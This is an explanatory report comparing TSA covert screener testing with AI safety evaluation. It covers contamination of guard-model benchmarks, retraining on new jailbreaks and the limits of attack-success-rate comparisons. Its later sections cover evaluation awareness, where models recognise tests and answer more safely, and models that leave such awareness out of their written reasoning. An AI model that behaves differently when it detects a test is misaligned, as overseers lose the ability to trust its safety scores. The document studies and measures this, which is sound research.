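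Oblakov and colleagues also tested contamination directly, by removing the Aegis prompts that exactly matched their training data and scoring the rest. F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. With the strictest cut, which also removed near matches, it was 0.809. Spiesberger and colleagues' result makes these small changes less reassuring. If training on some of a test's items also raises the score on the others, the score on the remaining prompts is inflated too. A better check is a set of prompts that the developers put aside before they begin.

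The team also had a set of 156 Russian dialogues that they scored once, after the model was final. The model missed 9% of the attacks, about the same as on the earlier sets, so a study that counted only misses would have found no problem. But it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on the two sets the team had used during development. The harmless replies were continuations of role-play, which may explain the false alarms.

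### Training on new jailbreaks

Although copies of a known attack make a poor test, they are useful for improving a defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly retrain their filters on the first few examples. They tried this with six known jailbreak strategies and three chatbots behind an input classifier. For each strategy, they took as few as one successful jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations with different harmful goals. They then compared five ways of using these imitations to improve the defence.

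Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on close variants and more than 15 on unfamiliar ones. Much of this improvement came from the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% without them and 1.3% with them. The researchers set the classifier's cut-off to keep refusals of ordinary requests at about their old level, so the gain did not come from making the classifier stricter.

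However, the second group was "unfamiliar" only in that it consisted of unseen variants of the same six strategies, such as the same trick with a different code. The result is good evidence that a filter can learn a strategy from one example, but it provides little evidence about how the filter would handle a seventh strategy. Nobody attacked the retrained filter using knowledge of how it worked, as later testers did with a dozen other defences.

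*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) later found that retraining alone has limits. A repeatedly retrained detector did poorly on two types of computer-generated attack that it had not encountered before. A second system, which tried to separate the adversarial wording from the rest of the input, caught four times as many of these attacks but still did worse on them than on standard jailbreaks.

A small change to an attack can defeat a filter trained on something very similar. Oblakov and colleagues trained their model on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, but their test converted a few letters differently, and the model missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After they matched the training data to the test and rebalanced the examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. An attacker could still convert the letters in a third way. The team also found that repeated rounds of training usually led the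 model either to catch more disguised attacks and stop more disguised but harmless requests, or to do less of both.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Most of the figures in this literature aren't suitable for ranking filters. When Oblakov and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, it caught 99% of the harmful prompts in one public set and 62% in another. In Young's study it caught 22%. The prompt sets differed, as did the instructions and the rules for reading the model's output.

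Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the studies estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

Some well-known jailbreak research fails it too. A published attack that sampled 392 responses to each request had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a rival that sampled only one. Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of this experiment on two of Meta's Llama 2 models. A single answer's chance of success stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply under settings that made the answers more varied.

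They then sent a Llama 2 model 160 requests from a different study, which had compared 17 jailbreaks, but used no jailbreak themselves. After 50 tries each, 83% of the requests had succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The graders were not identical, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least have to do better than repeating the plain request.

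Differences in the goals also affect success rates. Those 160 requests included the ten political prompts, only one of which clearly broke OpenAI's policy. When each request was sent once with no jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model, so a high rate can reflect harmless requests rather than a dangerous model. Grader error also differs between models in practice. In another study, two automated graders often scored one Claude model's particular way of declining as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models.

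Whoever pools several sets into one score must also choose which sets to include. Oblakov and colleagues' model ranks third of 35 when scores are averaged over all nineteen groups of tests, and fifth without the three groups that the team built itself.

Many prompt sets are also too small to reveal small differences between filters, a point that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to rare failures. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. A filter that lets through 5 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests may therefore be no better than one that lets through 10.

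### When a set is used up

A set of prompts is little use for ranking filters once most of them pass it. In a comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, four of the five guard models caught 99.0% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. One of the four was Llama Guard 3, which scored 62% on another set, so the tie is weak evidence of their quality. Similarly, no later model could improve on xAI's violation rate of 0.00 for Grok 4.20.

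One remedy is to draw harder tests from real use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) built test sets for six new threats mostly from the live traffic of a working product, and kept its training examples out of them. Such sets are harder to train on by accident and closer to what users send. However, they can include only attacks that somebody noticed, and outsiders usually can't inspect them.

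### Prompts and test objects

The screening companies knew what the FAA's standard test objects looked like, and the developer of a guard model can download JailbreakBench. These familiar tests are also easy ones, such as a gun in a tidy bag or a blunt request for malware. When a score falls on a more realistic test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the unfamiliar material or the added difficulty. This applies to both Dzakovic's drop from 90% to 10% for airports and Young's drop from 91% to 34%.

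An AI developer is much better placed to resolve it. In the 1990s the FAA's staff and tests both kept changing, but a developer can keep an old version of a filter, run it beside the new one on the same unseen prompts, and set both to the same false-alarm rate. The developer can also search the training data for test items, though imperfectly, while nobody can search a screener's memory.

Repairs also spread faster, because a company can replace every copy of a filter on its servers with a retrained one at once, and the training isn't lost to turnover as it was when many screeners quit soon after being trained. But identical copies share the same gaps, so a jailbreak that works on one should work on the rest, while a bag that gets past one tired screener may not get past the next. An AI developer can also train a filter on the test prompts by accident, by downloading a dataset that contains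 them, whereas a screening company had to coach its staff for the FAA's test deliberately.

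## Airport screeners who could tell they were being tested

At US airports, colleagues warned screeners about covert tests, and screeners sometimes recognised the testers or their bags. A screener who knows that a test is under way can often pass it just by paying closer attention until it ends. The test then measures how well screeners do when they are on guard, which is of limited use because real attackers give no warning. AI developers have a similar problem with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

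### Warnings at San Francisco and Jackson

When the TSA took over airport screening, Congress had it keep private screeners at a few airports as a trial. At one of them, San Francisco, the TSA hired Covenant Aviation Security, whose staff also ran a control centre with a large network of surveillance cameras. In February 2003 a security breach emptied the airport's largest terminal, disrupting more than 40 flights at an estimated cost of $800,000. Less than three weeks later, a news crew ran unauthorised tests at the checkpoints. The TSA's deputy director at the airport then had the control centre alert checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing started.

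By August 2003, control-centre staff were also following testers through the terminals on foot and on camera, according to the *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department. They broadcast the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints before the testers arrived. This went on through four rounds of tests, run by the Inspector General and the TSA's internal affairs office. It stopped in May 2004, when a control-centre employee refused to pass on the descriptions and asked Covenant's managers to step in. Until January 2005, staff still gave notice when testing began.

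The TSA's managers at the airport said they had wanted cameras on the testers so that the control centre could react quickly to a breach. That might explain the tracking, but not why anyone told the checkpoints whom to look for. The managers denied ordering the broadcasts and said that Covenant's employees alone were responsible for any such warnings. Covenant's officials and staff gave the Inspector General evidence that a member of the TSA's local management had given the spoken orders. The Inspector General's auditors confirmed that both organisations had compromised the tests and referred the TSA's part to the Inspector General's investigators.

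Screeners in Jackson, Mississippi, got even more detailed warnings in February 2004. The Inspector General found that TSA employees had told screeners the testers' gender and race, what weapons they carried and where the weapons were hidden, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008) noted that the TSA's own inspectors had cleared the airport's security director of leaking test information. It also cautioned that its findings did not show an agency-wide problem.

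Even a few known leaks make it hard to compare airports. Ervin (2007), in *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin Before the House Homeland Security Committee*, cited a news report that screeners had failed 75% of the TSA's covert tests at Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20% at San Francisco. He warned against concluding from San Francisco's score that private companies train screeners better, partly because his office had found no appreciable difference between private and federal screeners when he was the department's first Inspector General. He suggested tip-offs as another possible reason for the score. But if the TSA ran those tests after January 2005, the warnings that investigators documented had already stopped.

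### The e-mail of April 2006

In spring 2006, the Inspector General's auditors set out to test 14 airports in under three months. They were mainly testing how well airports and airlines controlled access to secure areas, but also planned to test TSA screeners. The auditors had reached their third airport, Jacksonville, when airline security staff began warning one another about them.

The warning reached NetHub, the office that passed messages between TSA headquarters and more than 400 airports. On 28 April NetHub sent it to about 388 TSA employees under the title "Notice of Possible Security Test". According to the message, two testers had been in Jacksonville that morning and in Charleston earlier in the week, and they used false identity cards and boarding passes with altered dates and tried to place bombs on aircraft. The message also mentioned that one tester did not match the photograph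 on her card, a detail staff could have used to recognise her.

The head of the TSA's security operations had not approved the message and had it recalled within 14 minutes. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that at least 187 people had read it anyway. The recipients included four officials at three of the airports still to be tested. Several senior TSA officials, including the agency's liaison to the auditors, knew about the e-mail but did not tell the Inspector General. The auditors went on to the remaining 11 airports without a chance to change their testers or methods.

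The e-mail became public in the autumn of 2007, and the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing that November. TSA head Kip Hawley told the committee in his opening statement, "There is no tip off and no cheating" (TSA, 2007). Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007) reported that he did call the e-mail a mistake. Hawley said the sender had thought the FAA and the Transportation Department were running the tests, which they had no business doing. Fox News' *TSA denies tipping off airport security screeners about covert tests* reported that he also said the sender had feared terrorists might be posing as transportation officials.

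Members of both parties challenged Hawley. Norman Dicks, a Democrat, could not see how Hawley could admit a mistake and still say there was no problem. Dan Lungren, a Republican, questioned Hawley's interpretation of events and wanted to see what the Inspector General concluded. Ervin, who testified at the same hearing, called for the sender to be fired and prosecuted.

In a 2009 report, the Inspector General accepted that the warning had begun outside the TSA but rejected the explanation about impostors. If TSA officials had really suspected that strangers were posing as federal agents and trying to put bombs on aircraft, they should have called the FBI, the air marshals or their own intelligence staff, and the Inspector General found no sign that anyone had. The office was hardly neutral, since it was judging a leak of its own tests, but the TSA could have answered this point with evidence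 of a single such call. The TSA still denied that it had compromised anything, arguing that others had spread the word first and that there was no evidence of an effect on the tests.

The TSA was right that nobody had shown an effect, since the Inspector General did not compare results from before and after the e-mail. People who had seen the results told Ervin they were "dismal", which, if true, suggests that the warning didn't help the airports much. The auditors could still have learned something from bad results, since airports are unlikely to do better without a warning than with one, but good results would have been much harder to interpret.

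In 2008 a House subcommittee approved a bill to stop government workers from tipping off screeners, SecurityInfoWatch reported. But someone at the airport has to know about a covert test, because an armed police officer might otherwise mistake the tester for a terrorist. The Inspector General gives security directors earlier notice than the TSA's own inspectors do. After the 2006 leak, it decided to keep doing so to avoid disrupting airport operations. The tests therefore still depend on local officials keeping them secret from their own staff.

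### Testers the screeners knew

Screeners who recognise the tester can tell they are being tested, even without a warning. From 2007 the TSA ran a national programme of covert tests in which staff at each airport recruited people to carry forbidden items through its checkpoints. By 2016 it was running about 6,500 tests a year. TSA headquarters came to doubt the results because some airports detected far more items than others in the same tests.

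In fiscal year 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports and find out whether the earlier results were real. The contractor finished its first round in October 2015. Its results differed from those of the local teams at most of the airports, and TSA officials told GAO that screeners had done worse against the contractor. The TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high, though the size of the difference is classified.

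Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted in 2016 said local teams had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. One airport had to rely on state and local government employees and on customs officers. A smaller one used new recruits, members of the National Guard, and staff from the FAA and the FBI. Many of these people worked in or around airports, and some may have looked more like government employees than holidaymakers.

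Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, adds that a tester who feels a professional bond with the screeners may unintentionally give the test away. Testers may also know the screeners personally and warn them, which Zenko says happens far too often in security testing generally. A local official who runs the tests has some reason to prefer good results, since bad ones reflect poorly on the airport.

Screeners' ability to tell they were being tested may not explain all of the difference in results. The contractor was supposed to run the same kind of test, but its staff could have hidden the items better or followed the instructions more closely. The TSA was still looking for the causes when GAO reported in 2016, though officials said the first results seemed to confirm their worries about the tests' secrecy.

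The TSA then extended the contractor's work by six months, and officials said the gap had narrowed. They attributed this to telling airport directors more often what the contractor had found and how to improve their own tests. That is plausible, especially since the directors now knew that somebody was checking. But the public account does not show whether the local detection rates fell or the contractor's rose. A fall in the local rates would suggest that local tests had become more realistic, while a rise in the contractor's might mean that screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the contractor's testers too.

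### Headquarters checks the local teams

In 2016 the TSA replaced the programme. Local teams still did most of the testing, but under new guidance they had to vary the day and hour of tests and could not recruit testers at the airport being tested. As a permanent check, six travelling teams from headquarters, about 30 people in all, repeated some of the same scenarios. These testers were also screeners and supervisors, but they had no connection with the airports they visited and had more training in running tests.

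The TSA compared the share of test objects that screeners detected in local tests with the share they detected in headquarters tests. If the local rate was much higher, managers took this as a sign that the local tests were unreliable. From fiscal year 2018, they judged airport and regional directors partly on keeping the two rates within a set number of percentage points of each other (the number is secret). Until then, a high local score had mostly made a director look good, but now it would count against the director if it was far above the headquarters score. An airport could still satisfy the rule while missing most of the test objects in both kinds of test.

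GAO made its own comparison in its 2019 audit, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. It divided the tests into three six-month periods and three types of test.

| Where the tester hid the test object | Were local and headquarters rates close enough? |
|---|---|
| Checked luggage | Yes, in all three periods |
| Carry-on bag | No, local rates were too high in all three periods |
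| On the tester's body | No, local rates were too high in all three periods |

The gaps at checkpoints had generally narrowed by early 2018 but were still larger than the TSA allowed.

The difference between checked luggage and checkpoints fits the idea that screeners were recognising testers, because a tester stands in front of the screeners at a checkpoint, while a checked bag normally reaches them without its owner. But the difference could also arise because a machine scans checked luggage automatically and raises an alarm if it detects something like an explosive. The result then depends less on how alert the screeners are, so a screener who knew about the test would have less opportunity to affect it.

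GAO's method may also have affected the size of the gap. The TSA compared the two rates only at airports that both kinds of team had tested, most of them large. GAO included local tests of the same scenarios at any airport, so part of its gap could reflect differences between airports. But screeners at small airports are also the most likely to know the tester.

GAO's auditors also found ways that screeners could recognize a local test. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and staff said this was routine. Screeners who knew the official's job could have guessed that a test was under way. At another airport, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because the local team used the same bag every time. The auditors watched 22 tests by local and headquarters teams. Screeners passed every local test but failed many of the headquarters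 ones. The sample was small, and the auditors chose the airports, but the pattern matches the national figures.

The TSA had been reporting the local detection rates every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and performance. TSA managers told GAO that the agency needed more reliable figures for these reports. In October 2018 the TSA told the budget office that it was reviewing the quality of its test results and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

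The TSA's Inspection office, which was to take over all the covert testing, already followed stricter rules. Its testers could not return to an airport within a set period, and they tested different checkpoints simultaneously and left after the first round. Inspection's managers said that once one checkpoint knew about a test, they had no reliable way to stop the news from reaching the others. The office also discarded a result if the screener had been tested with the same item before. These rules limit how many tests a team can run on each trip, which is a real drawback for an agency that screens passengers at about 440 airports.

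### Pictures of weapons in real bags

The TSA also tests screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to spot it and call for a search. The system measures how well screeners recognise weapons and gives them practice with things they almost never see. Airport directors review the scores every month and assign more training to screeners who score below a target.

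Inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary passengers' bags avoids the problem of familiar testers. But screeners could learn to recognise the images. A screener who has seen the same image of a gun ten times may remember it without being any better at finding other guns, much as a filter can learn the prompts in a published set.

Headquarters uses the scores to maintain the image library. Staff may replace an image that screeners nearly always spot with a harder one, and may check whether an image that screeners often miss is unrealistically difficult and needs adjusting. This should keep the library from becoming too easy, but it also makes average scores hard to compare from year to year, because both the images and the screeners change. Adjusting difficult images is also risky. Screeners may miss an image because it is badly made or because the weapon really is hard to see, and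 making the second kind easier would raise scores without making anyone safer.

The library also depended on incomplete data. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013, the worst of the six years it examined. Some airports had new X-ray machines that were not compatible with the software, so the TSA had switched the system off there for long periods. Others had old machines that could not send results automatically, and their staff had not sent them by hand. The TSA had no regular way to check which airports had reported. By 2014 all the airports in the two largest categories were sending data, but reporting from the smallest ones had generally got worse. Officials said some of the missing airports were seasonal or had lost their commercial flights, but admitted that this did not explain every gap.

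GAO decided that the data were too incomplete to describe national trends. Headquarters, which saw the system mainly as a tool for local directors, had never analysed the results it did receive for trends that might improve training.

### Why screeners miss rare weapons

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of overlapping objects, made to resemble X-rayed luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. The miss rate rose to 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and to 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers gave up searching sooner when tools were rare, though the tools were no harder to see.

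Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to say "yes" when the answer is nearly always "no". Suppose each bag gives a screener some level of suspicion, which averages 0 for harmless bags and 2 for bags with weapons, and varies around both averages with a standard deviation of 1. The screener stops every bag above some threshold. If a share *p* of bags contain weapons, the threshold that produces the fewest errors in total is

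1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

When half the bags contain weapons, the best threshold is 1, and the screener misses 16% of the weapons and stops 16% of the harmless bags. When one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, the best threshold rises to about 3.3. The screener then almost never stops a harmless bag but misses 90% of the weapons, despite being just as able to tell the two kinds of bag apart.

The volunteers' miss rate rose much less than this. A checkpoint should not aim for the fewest errors anyway, because a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. But screeners see needless searches lengthen the queue and annoy passengers every day, and they hardly ever find out about a miss.

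Volunteers in a laboratory have little training and little at stake, so the effect might have been weaker in professionals. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 new TSA screeners as part of their final evaluation after training. The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback on their answers. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got feedback on every answer. The fifth was like the first three.

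The screeners, like the volunteers, missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and were more willing to call a bag suspicious. The burst of frequent threats in the fourth block therefore seemed to help for at least a short time. However, the fourth block also differed from the earlier ones in its feedback, and the blocks always came in the same order, so feedback or practice could account for some of the improvement. The study also can't show whether experienced screeners would react the same way after years of seeing almost no bombs.

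These results are a reason to be careful with any test that contains many weapons. If half the images in a classroom exam show a weapon, screeners will probably do better on it than they would at a checkpoint, even if every image is realistic. Screeners could also do better than usual during a week of covert testing if they find out about it, because they will expect more weapons.

Threat image projection is a more complicated case, because its pictures appear during ordinary work. Hawley told the House committee in 2007 that the TSA ran more than 70,000 electronic tests a day, presumably with this system. If the TSA screened about as many bags as in 2014, that was roughly one test for every 80 bags, including checked luggage. Most screeners will never see a real bomb. The pictures could make them more likely to stop a real weapon, because they can't know in advance that it isn't another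 test.

But the benefit probably depends on how closely the real weapon resembles the pictures. A screener who sees several projected guns each week has reason to keep looking for guns, but would still almost never see a new type of bomb that is missing from the picture library. Screeners could have a good average score and still miss that bomb often. Where the TSA had switched the system off, screeners lost the regular practice as well as the test.

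Covert tests are much rarer. The 12,000 that GAO examined from fiscal year 2017 work out to about one for every 55,000 passengers, based on 2014 passenger numbers. That is too few to keep a screener in practice. But if screeners don't know about the tests, the results better predict how a checkpoint would do against a real bomb, because the test object is almost as unexpected.

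## AI models that can tell they are being tested

Airport screeners can recognise a tester's face or be warned by a colleague, but an AI model receives only text. Many test prompts don't read like ordinary messages, and recent models can usually tell the two apart. A model that refuses more often when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use. The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that this recognition changes what they do.

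### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. When Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, leading models did substantially better than chance, according to a summary in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues in its written reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled came largely from users trying out the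 model or seeking help with schoolwork.

Even such an accurate detector would usually be wrong when it flagged a conversation as a test, because tests are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, only about 2% of flagged conversations would be tests. A model that became cautious whenever it suspected a test would also be cautious in about one real conversation in twenty.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell, but not whether the question affects its work when nobody asks. To study that, researchers read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's samples from tests of deception and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In most of the test samples, the model did not mention being tested, although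 it could identify the tests almost perfectly when asked.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed, because its written reasoning can leave out things that affect its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

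Researchers can also use a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is processing a test. A probe can detect recognition that the model never writes down, but it may instead be detecting a feature that tests often share, such as an exam format. The probe that Feng and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Researchers can then suppress the activity and see what the model does. If they have suppressed only the recognition, the result is evidence of whether recognition affects the model's behavior.

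### Whether recognition changes the answer

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, tested 17 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used 440 harmful requests from one public set and 313 from another, StrongREJECT, adding a known role-play jailbreak to the latter. They tested each model with eight sets of background instructions. The plainest contained no hint of a test. Another stated that the model was undergoing a formal evaluation and described the subject, the scoring and the possible consequences. Others included records of the model's five most recent test exchanges. A separate model checked the written reasoning for signs that the tested model had recognized the evaluation, and its judgments matched those of humans on 95% of 400 samples.

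On StrongREJECT, telling the models about the test raised the share of safe answers for 14 of the 17, and the average across all 17 rose from 24% to 43%. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of safe answers, and the second is the share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned a test.

| Model | No hint | Told about the test | Shown records of earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 8%, 1% |
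| Llama 3.3 70B | 5%, 0% | 10%, 1% | 23%, 0% |
| Mistral Large | 3%, 0% | 78%, 74% | 92%, 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55%, 3% | 100%, 94% | 93%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1%, 6% | 34%, 80% | 7%, 92% |

Small models hardly reacted, while some large ones changed a lot. Fan and colleagues calculated that models with records of earlier tests were 2.3 times as likely as models without them to recognise a test, and that their safety scores were 19% higher.

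But recognising a test and answering safely often did not go together. With the records, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test 92% of the time but gave safe answers only 7% of the time. Llama's safe answers rose although it never mentioned a test. When the researchers gave Mistral Large the same records but added a false statement that no test was under way, mentions fell from 97% to 6%, yet safe answers fell only to 72%. The models may have recognised the test without writing it down, or the records, which tracked each model's recent behaviour, may have led it to repeat its earlier refusals.

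The instructions that announced the test are also hard to interpret, because telling a model that examiners will score it on handling harmful requests comes close to telling it to refuse them. Two later studies suggest that what a test appears to be about affects a model more than the mere fact of being tested.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran one model, Qwen3-32B, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. They had chosen the requests that prompted the most talk of testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it treated the request as a test of its safety. Some of the gap may reflect the requests themselves, since a blatantly harmful one could prompt both a refusal and a remark about safety testing.

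To check for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about testing into reasoning that had not mentioned it, then let the model continue. Refusal rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing its ability to refuse and one about testing whether it could follow complex instructions. (One passage of the paper gives the direction the wrong way round, apparently by mistake, since the discussion says that talk of abilities led to fewer refusals.)

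In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, responded to warnings and restrictions they came across. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other.

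All six models in that study behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for those that most often wrote down a wrong purpose. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, the opposite of the usual worry. But heeding a warning during a task is different from refusing a harmful request, so these results don't show whether refusal scores are too high or too low.

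The newest models may react more strongly. In a quick, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line, which described the task as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line included the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

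### What developers report

In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it had noticed the test. It did so in 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the blog post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic then withheld the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the relevant passage from the model's system card, the technical report on abilities and risks that developers publish with most major releases. The tests used far-fetched scenarios meant to provoke blackmail or attempted murder. The model often wrote that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic no longer trusted them to show what it would do in a real emergency. Withholding the results was reasonable because the tests were compromised, but it left readers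 without a figure.

Later cards also count recognition that appears only in a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, a judge scores it from 1 to 10, and the reported share covers scores of 6 or more. These figures aren't comparable with the older counts of written remarks. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, an estimate readers need to correct the safety scores.

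Other developers' models show the same ability. Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

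Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal activity associated with tests. In Claude Opus 4.6, this led to "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects on other tests, according to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

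Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model might be more willing to help with misuse outside tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. In that case, it would do the same with a real criminal's request, and the original score would be about right.

Feng and colleagues found evidence for another explanation, that suppression may weaken refusal directly. In the open model QwQ-32B, they identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated mentions of a test. It also reduced refusals, even on requests where the model didn't mention a test with or without the change. With 30,000 neurons held steady, the refusal rate on those requests dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing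 the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

They estimated that losing the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to the internal signal for refusal, and the rest could be due to unspoken awareness or other side effects. If Claude models work in a similar way, Anthropic's experiments overstate how much recognising a test improves the models' behaviour. Nobody has shown that Claude models do work this way, and the breakdown comes from one much smaller model.

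### Classifiers without a motive

A plain classifier's training doesn't reward it for behaving better during a test, because it rewarded correct labels no matter who sent the text. If its cut-off is fixed, the classifier also doesn't flag text more readily after a run of harmful prompts, whereas a human screener might become more suspicious during a week of tests. Fan and colleagues draw a similar contrast with face recognition, where testers usually only need to measure accuracy. This is less clear for a guard model built from a chatbot, especially one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

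A classifier can still do better on tests than in real use, because it may have learned the style of public prompt sets. Testers can check for this with new prompts, which they don't need to disguise as ordinary use.

Chatbots may not need a motive to change their behavior during a test either, and the effect on the score is the same with or without one. Fan and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of evaluation faking, and suggest that a model could pick up the habit from human writing in which students and job candidates adapt to their examiners.

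### Borrowing the airport remedies

Airports made testers harder to recognize by using people the screeners didn't know. AI developers can go further by using real conversations. If a model's entire input is identical in a test and in real use, it can't tell the two apart, so on average it must respond the same way. Williams and colleagues came close to this by cutting off real ChatGPT conversations at a user's message and having a new model write the next reply. On each of their three measures, the rate of evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

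The method also predicted behaviour fairly well. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. That comparison covers only the categories that both methods tested. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. They also underestimated the frequency of one fault by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't fully match the live product.

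Agents are harder to test this way because their work depends on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of an agent's tools. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, a detector mistook the simulated result for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without those aids, the detector made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

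Varying the day and hour of tests has no close counterpart in AI testing, because a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't know that a test took place yesterday. A model with a memory does know, as Fan and colleagues' records of earlier tests showed, so testers should clear its memory between tests. Models can also learn about tests from their training data. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of specific tests from that data, but says the case for this rests mainly on intuition and argument so far.

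Outsiders can use public chat records to check a developer's results, much as the TSA's contractor checked local teams' results. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of which of two OpenAI models would behave better were correct 63.9% of the time. A developer can also compare test results with what its model later does in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The TSA couldn't make this comparison for bombs, because real ones almost never reach a checkpoint.

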